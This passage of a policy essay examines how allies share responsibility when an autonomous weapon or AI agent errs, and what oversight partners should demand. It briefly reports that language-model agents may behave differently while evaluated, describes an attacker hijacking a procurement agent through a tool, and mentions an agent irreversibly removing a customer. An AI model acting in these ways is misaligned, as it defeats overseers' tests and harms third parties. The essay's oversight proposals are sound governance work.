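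Oktenli supports this by analogy with Chinese maritime militias and Russian pressure on NATO members, but gives no example of a state mapping an alliance's autonomous weapons in this way. A could also make the mapping harder by changing its settings. Visible differences might even help C, because if D knows that only A's vessels fire without human approval, D has a reason to blame A alone.

Whether D makes that distinction depends on what it wants. An adversary may help to cause an incident and then hold its neighbours responsible. Ukrainian military drones repeatedly strayed into Finnish and Baltic airspace in 2026, and *We have our plans* (24 Kanal, 2026) reports that Russian electronic warfare may have pushed them off course. In July, Russian deputy foreign minister Mikhail Galuzin nevertheless said that the Baltic states had been enabling Ukraine's attacks, according to *Baltic States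 Provide Airspace for Ukrainian Drones Attacking Russian Infrastructure* (Sputnik, 2026). Sputnik is Russian state media, so its report is good evidence of what Russia was willing to allege, but not of what the Baltic states did.

An accusation falls far short of an attack. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night before 11 November. NATO scrambled jets, and the three governments briefly told people to take shelter. Four months after Galuzin's statement, the concern was still that the war might spill over.

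Clear rules of movement would remove some of the ambiguity. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a tabletop game by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. In the game, the United States supported the Philippines against China in the South China Sea, and both powers deployed large uncrewed fleets. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt public safety rules for uncrewed vessels even if China refused to. Existing rules often assume a crew, for instance by requiring a lookout. Rules on how to pass another ship give D little to exploit, but publishing the distance at which A's vessel fires would give D information it would otherwise need its five boats to get.

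### Losing a machine and losing a crew

Even if D blames the whole coalition, each partner still has to decide whether to fight. Beckley's study of American conflicts suggests that this decision depends more on a state's own interests than on its alliances, and an incident at sea does little to change those interests. This argument is weaker for C, because D could attack C whether or not C chose to fight, as Iran did with the Gulf states.

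Another objection is that governments react less strongly when they lose a machine than when they lose people. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the presence of a crew affects the response. He divided 28 people with American military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to a fictional country that had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, and three that it had carried a crew of four, all of whom had died.

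None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, and all three crewed-aircraft teams did. One drone team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." If the crew had made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike anyway, this exact split would occur by chance once in 35 times. Seven games cannot establish much more than that, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. They too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

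These results are limited because the players were planning for American forces and a person was flying the drone remotely. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down drones because they expected little retaliation, so there may be more incidents even if the response to each is restrained. He adds in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that a drone attack is less likely to offend the target state's honour. But he told MIT News, in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that the effect of greater autonomy was still an open question.

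The wargames are about a state that loses its own machine, whereas in the patrol case D has lost eight people. The wargames suggest that A might let the matter rest if D sank A's vessel in return, but they give no reason to think that D would overlook the fishing boat.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes an older wargame that supports the same conclusion. In it, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance a dominant China, and everyone had autonomous systems. Players changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, and the speed of the machines led to unintended escalation. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, who worked on the game, recalls speculating that robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. But once the first people died in the game, "it was a different game after that". A single exploratory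 game cannot show how likely such escalation is, but it suggests a problem for partners. A could raise its vessel's autonomy to impress D without B and C knowing that the vessel sailing beside them might now behave differently.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled experiment from early 2023. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, had to defend a treaty ally against a nuclear rival whose moves followed an escalating script. One group knew how far the rival had built AI into its forces, and the other knew only that it had some AI. The two groups' responses were about equally forceful in the first round. In the third, after widespread conventional strikes, the less informed group responded more forcefully. Players in both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis down.

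That last finding supports the view that people remain in charge, but the experiment's design partly guaranteed it, because the players received a briefing before each decision and none of their machines opened fire between rounds. The experiment is stronger evidence that secrecy about AI can make a conventional response harsher.

A more recent survey experiment, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), examined public perceptions of Russian nuclear threats against NATO. It found that when the threat was automated, the public's belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake rose by over 13 percentage points. If D's leaders think about machines in the same way, they may more readily believe A's claim that the sinking was an accident. They may also expect another accident and decide to destroy the vessel first.

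Other researchers now have AI models play the wargames themselves. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that the models escalate because of the objectives a game gives them rather than any disposition of their own, but acknowledges that three cases with a few runs each cannot settle the question. Such games are even weaker evidence of how D's cabinet would react to eight deaths.

### The patrol, minute by minute

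The fourth premise depends on how much time B and C have. In the timeline below, the vessel fires at minute 0 and people make the decisions on D's side. The times are assumptions, but D takes about as long to reply as Iran took to hit its neighbours.

| Minute | Event | What B or C could still do |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | The vessel leaves C's port | C could refuse to let it sail; B could object that A has not tested the new model |
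| −2 | C's radar picks up the fishing boat | C could warn A or cut the feed, if an operator sees the danger |
| 0 | The vessel fires | Nothing |
| 5 | A's control room realises what the vessel has hit | Nothing, because A has not told them |
| 15 | A informs B and C | C could cut the feed and close its port to the vessel; both could send help to survivors |
| 30 | D demands to know who fired | Both could tell D that they did not, and offer their records |
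| 60 | A announces that "the patrol" acted in self-defence | Both could contradict A publicly |
| 150 | D's cabinet meets | Both could still appeal to D, directly or through another government |
| 170 | D's missile hits C's port | C could choose not to strike back |

The vessel's speed accounts for two of these minutes. B and C lose far more time waiting for A to tell them what has happened. Their best chance to dissociate themselves comes between minutes 15 and 60, before A speaks for all three. This may not work, since D might not believe them or might want to destroy the port anyway, but they have time to try.

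Coalition governments have much less time to decide if D has automated its reply. Suppose a coastal battery in D fires at every ship in the formation three minutes after the sinking and hits a crewed supply ship from C, which does not yet know about the fishing boat. If another of C's ships automatically fires back at the battery, C has used force against D by minute 4 without any decision by its government. The machine-speed argument is strongest in this case, which requires automation on both sides.

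Some ways of staying out of a conflict take no time. If C's treaty with A excludes the patrol's waters, C has no legal duty to join A however fast events move, though the exclusion would not protect C from a missile strike.

### From an accident to a war

For the sinking to entangle C, it would probably have to kill people, as it did, because states often tolerate the loss of a machine. D would also have to think the attack was deliberate, expect more attacks, or already want a reason to fight, because a government that wants to avoid war can accept an apology and compensation. D would then have to strike C as well as A, either before C could dissociate itself from the attack or because D did not believe C when it did. Finally, the strikes would have to do C serious damage, whether or not C fired back.

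The stray drones over the Baltic led to alerts and accusations, but Russia did not attack the countries they flew over. The Gulf states were attacked within hours of their partner deliberately starting a war. Neither case shows an autonomous system's mistake pulling an ally into a war. C cannot control what D believes or wants, but it can insist that A's vessel report every shot to all three governments at once, so that C does not lose the first fifteen minutes.

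## What oversight each partner should demand

C would like to monitor A's vessel and be able to stop it, but its lawyers may advise against both. More control over the vessel would make it easier for D to argue that the sinking was partly C's act, and more knowledge of what the vessel was doing would make it easier to prove that C kept helping after it knew of the danger. Z has a similar problem with X's purchasing program, because an equal right of control can make Z a member of a joint enterprise even if Z never uses it.

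Ignorance is a weak defence where the test is what a partner should have known, and even under the stricter test of actual knowledge, a court may treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them. Ignorance also does nothing to prevent a sinking or a missile strike on the port. C is better off asking for some kinds of control and declining others.

### Knowing, refusing, stopping and directing

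| Right | What C could do with it | Effect on C's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| To know | Read test results, logs and incident reports | Does not make the shot C's act, but makes further help risky once the reports show a danger |
| To refuse | Withhold its own port, radar or staff | Very little, because C is only limiting its own contribution |
| To stop | Halt A's vessel | Some, because D can argue that C could have prevented the shot |
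| To direct | Choose targets or approve each shot | The most, because the order or approval is C's own act |

In tort law, knowledge without control often creates no liability. Anadarko and MOEX defeated the negligence claims over the Macondo blowout even though claimants argued that both companies could see data from the well. C is in a weaker position because it keeps supplying a radar feed that helps the vessel find its targets. It therefore needs a right to withdraw the feed as well as a right to information, because information it could not act on would be evidence against it.

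A right to stop the vessel carries more legal risk. In a case over the deaths of Hasan Nuhanović's father and brother, a Dutch appeal court held in 2011 that effective control depended partly on whether the state had the power to prevent the conduct. That case concerned the Netherlands' own battalion, so it is weaker authority against C, whose sailors never operated the vessel.

The right to stop the vessel may be worth having even if it makes C more likely to have to pay for the vessel's mistakes. Suppose the vessel has a 4% chance each year of making a fatal mistake, each mistake costs 20 million, and C has a one in four chance of having to pay all of it. C's expected cost is 200,000 a year. If a stop control halved the chance of a mistake but doubled C's chance of having to pay, C's expected cost would stay the same, but fewer people would die and D would have fewer reasons to fire at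 C's port.

C should not ask to approve individual shots unless it is willing to answer for them. Oil companies divide control in a similar way in their joint ventures, where one company operates the well and a committee of all the owners votes on the budget and work plan, usually in proportion to their shares. Z could likewise ask to vote on the program's spending limits but not on its daily running. But a committee works slowly and sees mainly what the operator shows it. BP's partners approved money for the Macondo well, but BP and its contractors made the decisions that led to the blowout.

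### What official texts ask of the owner

The main American text on what a careful owner should do is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic testing and designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request operator input. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They must approve it again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

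The directive does not apply to cyber operations, mines or unarmed machines, so it would not cover an unarmed reconnaissance drone whose error leads a partner's weapon to the wrong building.

The directive may also change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. No new version appears to be public. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), the directive had no fixed revision cycle before this. An ally that wants these protections should copy them into its own agreement with the United States, because if the agreement merely refers to the directive, the protections could shrink every year without any negotiation.

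NATO's autonomy plan applies six principles of responsible use to autonomous systems that rely on AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The American directive's version of governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO has assigned its Data and AI Review Board to help put the principles into practice. The plan aims for allies to manage different levels of autonomy together, but it contains no rule on which ally may inspect or halt another's machine.

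The most useful guidance for software like X's is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by cyber agencies from every Five Eyes country. It advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, give each agent the fewest permissions it needs, and require human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. By this standard, X should never have let its program order 3 million worth of valves on its own. The guidance is not binding, but the warehouse company's lawyers could cite it as evidence of what a careful firm does.

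All these texts are addressed to organisations that build or use the systems. None gives C or Z a right to see test results or to halt anything, so supporting partners have to obtain those rights by agreement.

### Before deployment

The first demand is a written statement of what the system may do, where and for how long. States have long set such limits on how a coalition may use their soldiers, through what are called national caveats. Germany attached a caveat to data in 2007, when it sent Tornado reconnaissance aircraft to Afghanistan. Its parliament approved the mission on the understanding that NATO's force would restrict the sharing of the pictures with the separate American-led counter-terrorism operation. B could restrict the use of its training images in the same way, for instance by allowing A to use them to recognise warships but not to choose targets without human approval.

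Caveats can leave a coalition unable to act, as in Kosovo in March 2004, when national restrictions kept some NATO peacekeepers from controlling riots in which 19 people died. Caveats are also hard to enforce once the other partner has what it wants. Germany could not easily check who had looked at a photograph, and B would find it even harder to check what A had done with a trained model.

In software, a caveat can be a setting that the program cannot change. This is more reliable than an instruction to a soldier if somebody enters it correctly, but X forgot to enter its cap of 500,000. The Five Eyes agencies describe a similar failure in a hypothetical organisation. It gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's powers, and changes contracts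 and approves payments. Y and Z should therefore ask to see the settings at the start and at regular intervals.

They should also ask which of the program's actions X can undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported an incident in which an AI agent removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request, and then could not undo the removal. X's program could safely request prices and reserve stock by itself, but a person should approve any signature, payment or login to an outsider's server.

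Second, each partner should demand detailed test evidence rather than a statement that the system passed. Suppose A reports that its vessel met 1,000 fishing boats in tests and mistook none of them for a warship. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or about seven mistakes a year if the vessel meets 200 boats a month. If only 50 of the 1,000 were wooden boats like the ones D's fishermen use, the error rate for those boats could be nearly 6%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, A would need about 30,000 encounters without a mistake, most of them probably simulated.

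B and C should therefore ask how many boats of each kind the tests included, and whether the vessel was using C's radar feed during them. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* recommends testing military AI in situations close to those a coalition will face, because partners pass their systems' output to one another. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents built on language models may behave differently while someone is evaluating them, so a good test result gives X's partners weaker evidence than the same result would for a simpler program.

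Third, C could reasonably ask A for a summary of its review of the weapon under the law of war, identifying the version A reviewed, the targets and waters it considered, and any conditions it imposed. If A has retrained the model since, C could tell from the summary that the review is out of date. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, in this case A, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not require A to show its review to B or C, and states rarely publish theirs. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews new weapons as a matter of policy.

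Documents help only if someone on the receiving side can judge them. The Dutch learned this after Hawija, where their red-card holder had neither independent intelligence nor a military lawyer. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025), their position improved within months because they put the right people in the right headquarters. In 2025 the defence ministry announced that it would seek letters of intent from the countries it regularly works with, to settle before a coalition begins how the partners will limit and report civilian harm. The ministry has since promised to include legal and intelligence expertise in the approval of every strike, as Just Security reports, and to tell parliament at the start of an operation how good its intelligence is.

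These are good reforms for a country in B's or C's position, and they cost little compared with an aircraft. But a letter of intent is normally not binding, and the Netherlands will probably still depend on American intelligence. A Dutch lawyer can ask when the Americans last checked a building. The lawyer cannot make them check it again, but can advise the red-card holder to refuse the mission.

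### Red cards and keys

A red card works best when its holder can see every mission. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, allies could object to targets, and the French president, Jacques Chirac, later took credit for saving bridges in Belgrade. But the United States kept some of its aircraft, including the B-2 bomber, under separate orders that its allies did not see, so no ally could have refused the mission on 7 May in which a B-2 bombed the Chinese embassy and killed three people. The CIA had confused the embassy with the headquarters of a Yugoslav military agency.

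A red card also gives a country power only over its own forces. If the Dutch had declined to bomb Hawija, another coalition member might have done it. C has no weapons on A's vessel, so its red card would have to apply to the port and radar feed it provides. C could refuse them for a particular patrol or area, or for an untested version of the model.

Britain had stronger control over the 60 American-built Thor missiles it hosted between 1958 and 1963. Launching a nuclear attack took two keys. A British officer held the key that started the launch, and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead, so either government could prevent an attack.

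A second key would not suit C. It would give C a veto but also responsibility, because if both governments turned their keys, both would have launched the missile. Using a second key also takes time. The Thor countdown, during which the crew had to fuel the missile, lasted about 15 minutes, whereas C's radar picks up the fishing boat only two minutes before A's vessel fires.

### Why a live veto fails

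Suppose B and C each appoint an officer who must approve every shot, and each officer answers within the two minutes 80% of the time. If their delays are unrelated, both will answer in time in 64% of cases. In the other 36%, the vessel needs a rule for handling a missing answer. If a missing answer counts as refusal, the vessel will often fail to fire when it is really under attack. If it counts as approval, B and C will have approved shots their officers never examined, which is the worst legal result for them.

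Approval that arrives in time may do little to prevent a mistake either. The officers would see the same mistaken classification the vessel was acting on, just as the Patriot crew in 2003 saw a Tornado displayed as a missile. More officers would help only if they had another source of information and time to use it.

The partners should instead agree in advance on when the vessel may fire, and have it hold fire in every other case. For the patrol, the rules might be:

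- The vessel may fire without approval only at an incoming missile, or at an uncrewed boat that is attacking a ship in the patrol.
- It may do so only inside an agreed area and for twelve hours, after which the weapon locks until A renews the permission.
- If it cannot classify a contact with enough confidence, or loses its link to A, it holds fire and calls for a person.

Both official approaches support this. The American directive requires limits on time and area, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer. Under these rules, the vessel could have fired on the fishing boat only by mistaking it for an uncrewed attacker. That error is still possible, but it is narrower, and A could test for it.

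Agreeing to the rules is still an act of C's government, so C could be responsible for helping to set them if they permitted unlawful attacks. But its lawyers would have weeks to examine a rule, compared with two minutes for a shot.

If D knows that the vessel stops shooting when it loses its link, D can disarm it by jamming the signal. The partners might accept the loss of an uncrewed boat, but not of a crewed ship sailing beside it, so the vessel should keep a narrow power to defend that ship against missiles even without a link. The American directive similarly exempts systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks from its special senior review, if an operator supervises them and their targets are objects rather than people.

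### Common rules for stopping

Oktenli, who coined "entrapment at machine speed", made three proposals in the same article for Global Security Review:

- **Authority profiles.** Each ally would publish a standard declaration of what its systems may attack, when they must ask a human, and how someone can recall them.
- **Shared reversion standards.** Anyone in a combined force could halt any of its systems through one common, tested procedure, whatever flag the system flies.
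- **An autonomy annex.** Allies would agree beforehand how to report, review and, if necessary, walk back an engagement by one partner's machine. The model is the guidelines on extended deterrence that the United States and Japan issued in December 2024.

C would learn from the profiles before the patrol that A's vessel may fire and C's may not. The partners should exchange sensitive details, such as firing distances, in secret and publish only the principles.

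The common stop procedure is the most valuable of the three and the hardest to build safely, because D would want to steal a code that halts every vessel in the patrol. A stolen code would do less damage if it only made the vessels hold fire and left them able to steer and report. The partners should also test the procedure at the start of each patrol, because an untested one might fail when they need it. It would not have saved the fishing boat, since nobody knew of the mistake until after the shot, but it could prevent a second sinking.

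American policy leaves room for an ally to have such a control, but probably not a supplier. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on, but it does not mention allied governments. A company can still try to limit the use of its model by contract, but it may face consequences for doing so. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon now wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic early in 2026 after the company refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A supplier in that position has most of its influence before it delivers the model.

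An annex would help C mainly after a shot is fired. It could require A to report every engagement to all three governments at once and forbid A to speak for "the patrol" without their consent.

### When the model changes

These agreements lose much of their value if A can retrain the model without telling anyone. AUKUS partners have retrained models in flight. The American directive requires new approval only when a change is substantial, which leaves the American authorities to judge which changes are substantial.

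B and C could ask for a simpler rule, under which any change to what the vessel can recognise or attack would require repeating an agreed set of tests, including tests on pictures of D's fishing boats. For smaller changes, A would only have to give notice. If a new version performed worse, A would go back to the old one. The Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping earlier versions for this purpose.

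They also suggest that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected code. C's radar could then send data only to versions on an agreed list, which would enforce the notice rule without an officer watching a screen. This would carry little legal risk, because C would only be withholding its own help. The check would not show whether the approved version was any good.

### After an incident

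Each partner should receive its own copy of the logs as the system records them. A useful log would contain the sensor images, the classification and its confidence, the model version, the settings, and the times at which control passed between partners. Neither the agent nor its operator should be able to alter the copies. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping agents away from their logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

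The partners should keep full logs for at least ten years, because the claims over Hawija and Mosul came up long after the attacks. The Netherlands lost the Chora case because its records did not support its account of the attack. Full logs are large, repetitive and hard to search, and they can be misleading, since an attacker who takes over a trusted agent leaves records that look legitimate. C's copy could also help D prove what C knew, but a partner that behaved well has more to gain than to lose from good records.

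The demand for prompt notice comes from the Dutch experience at Mosul. The investigators recommended that future partners inform the Netherlands "directly and without exception" of any report within the coalition that Dutch weapons may have harmed civilians. Any such clause should include the word "possible", because a lack of firm evidence stopped the formal reporting of suspected deaths at both Mosul and Hawija. The Dutch also did not ask CENTCOM about Mosul until 2023, so a partner should follow local news and reports from monitoring groups, as the investigators advised.

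Hosts may need notice even earlier, because C can hardly set conditions for a weapon that it does not know is in its port. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June whether, and how regularly, it briefs allies on autonomous weapons that it fields in or moves through their territory.

Civil aviation offers the best precedent for a joint inquiry. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and where its operator is based, can each send a representative. By analogy, B could send one because its data shaped the model, and C because it supplied the radar feed. This arrangement is weakest when the investigating government is itself to blame. Iran led the inquiry after its own forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, and Ukraine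 and Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, rejected Iran's account as inadequate. The patrol partners could reduce this problem by having someone from outside the coalition lead the inquiry.

They should also fix their shares of any compensation before the first patrol. NATO's formula is a good start, but it leaves out a partner that only supplied data or a model, so the patrol agreement should give B a share too. X's agreed share is useful to Z only if X can pay it, so Z should ask for proof of insurance or a bank guarantee, and ask again every year.

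Finally, each partner should demand terms for leaving the coalition. A state can withdraw its troops quickly. Spain's new government announced in April 2004 that it would pull its troops out of Iraq, and they were gone within weeks. Data is harder to withdraw, because A's model will still have learned from B's images after B leaves, and removing their influence may require training a new model. B should get A to agree in advance to remove that influence, or at least to stop using the model after a set date.

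Leaving a partnership does not cancel old debts either. Under the Revised Uniform Partnership Act, a former partner can also be liable for contracts made within two years after it leaves, if the other side reasonably believed it was still a partner and had no notice of its departure. If Z leaves the venture, it should tell every supplier the program has dealt with.

### Secrecy, cost, speed and loyalty

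A may refuse much of this on grounds of secrecy, and its reasons may be genuine. *Civilian Protection in Partnered Conflicts* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and colleagues, 2018) describes how states withhold intelligence even from close allies to protect sources and prevent leaks. In Afghanistan, the United States often asked partners to carry out missions without being able to tell them why. Information could take so long to clear for release that it was no longer useful.

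B rarely needs A's secrets to check A's vessel. B could give A a sealed set of test images and receive only the scores. One cleared officer from B could read the legal review at A's headquarters without taking a copy home. C could hold encrypted logs that open only after an incident, and only if the head of the inquiry agrees. None of these is as good as full access. For example, A could run the test on a different version of the system, though a version check would make that harder.

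Secrecy also gives suppliers some bargaining power. Lewis and colleagues note that a state may set conditions for releasing intelligence, such as regular training in the law of war, protection for civilians beyond what the law requires, and a right to scrutinise operations that rely on the intelligence. B could ask for the same in return for its images.

Cost is a better objection for a small partner. In the 1980s, Britain could have had a dual key for the American cruise missiles at Greenham Common if it had bought the missiles, but the government declined. It relied instead on an understanding that using the bases in an emergency would be a joint decision. Oversight can also create liability, as Z found when it missed two alerts. A partner should promise only the monitoring it has the staff to do.

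Some demands will slow operations down. Agreeing on firing limits takes time only once, before the patrol, but repeated testing could delay an urgent update. If D changes its tactics and A has a better model the same evening, A could lose a ship while waiting a week for tests. One compromise is to let A use the new version at once to defend itself, at its own risk, while B and C suspend their support until they have seen the test results.

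Fear of abandonment is the hardest objection to answer because it applies even when a demand is reasonable. If C asks for too much, A may move its vessel to another port, and C may lose the ally that protects it. C has the most leverage before A has the port, and more if B makes the same requests. C may also underestimate its leverage. Gallego warned that an incident with an autonomous weapon could lead hosts to restrict or revoke American access to bases and airspace, and a government that fears losing a base has its own reason to accept some checks.

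Gallego also pointed out that an adversary might deliberately trigger an accident for this purpose. If C's agreement expelled A automatically after any civilian death, D could get rid of the patrol by causing one. C should reserve the right to suspend its support during an inquiry, and decide on expulsion afterwards.

### Minimum demands

A partner that cannot get everything it asks for should start with the demands in its own row. These demands assume that A or X keeps command of the system.

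| Position | Before deployment | During deployment | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fielding partner (A, X) | Records of where the partners' data and models came from, and their known gaps; each partner's caveats in writing | Immediate warning of any error a partner notices; clear times for every transfer of control | Partners' data and sensor records for use in court; agreed contributions to compensation |
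| Supplier of data or models (B, or a developer) | Written limits on use; scores on its own test images | Notice of every retraining; a right to stop supplying | Reports of errors linked to its data; a seat on the inquiry; an end date for use of the model if it leaves |
| Host (C) | Notice of what will operate from its territory; summary of the legal review; agreed limits on targets, area and time | Automatic report of every shot; a tested stop procedure; a right to close the port and cut the feed | Its own copy of the logs; a seat on the inquiry; no statement in its name without consent; reimbursement |
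| Partner that only funds or endorses (Z, or a state giving political backing) | A ceiling on its contribution; spending and authority limits that outsiders can see; proof that the fielding partner can pay | Regular summaries; a vote on the limits but not on daily operation; no monitoring duty it cannot perform | Prompt notice of suspected harm; a promise of reimbursement backed by insurance; a right to leave and to announce it |
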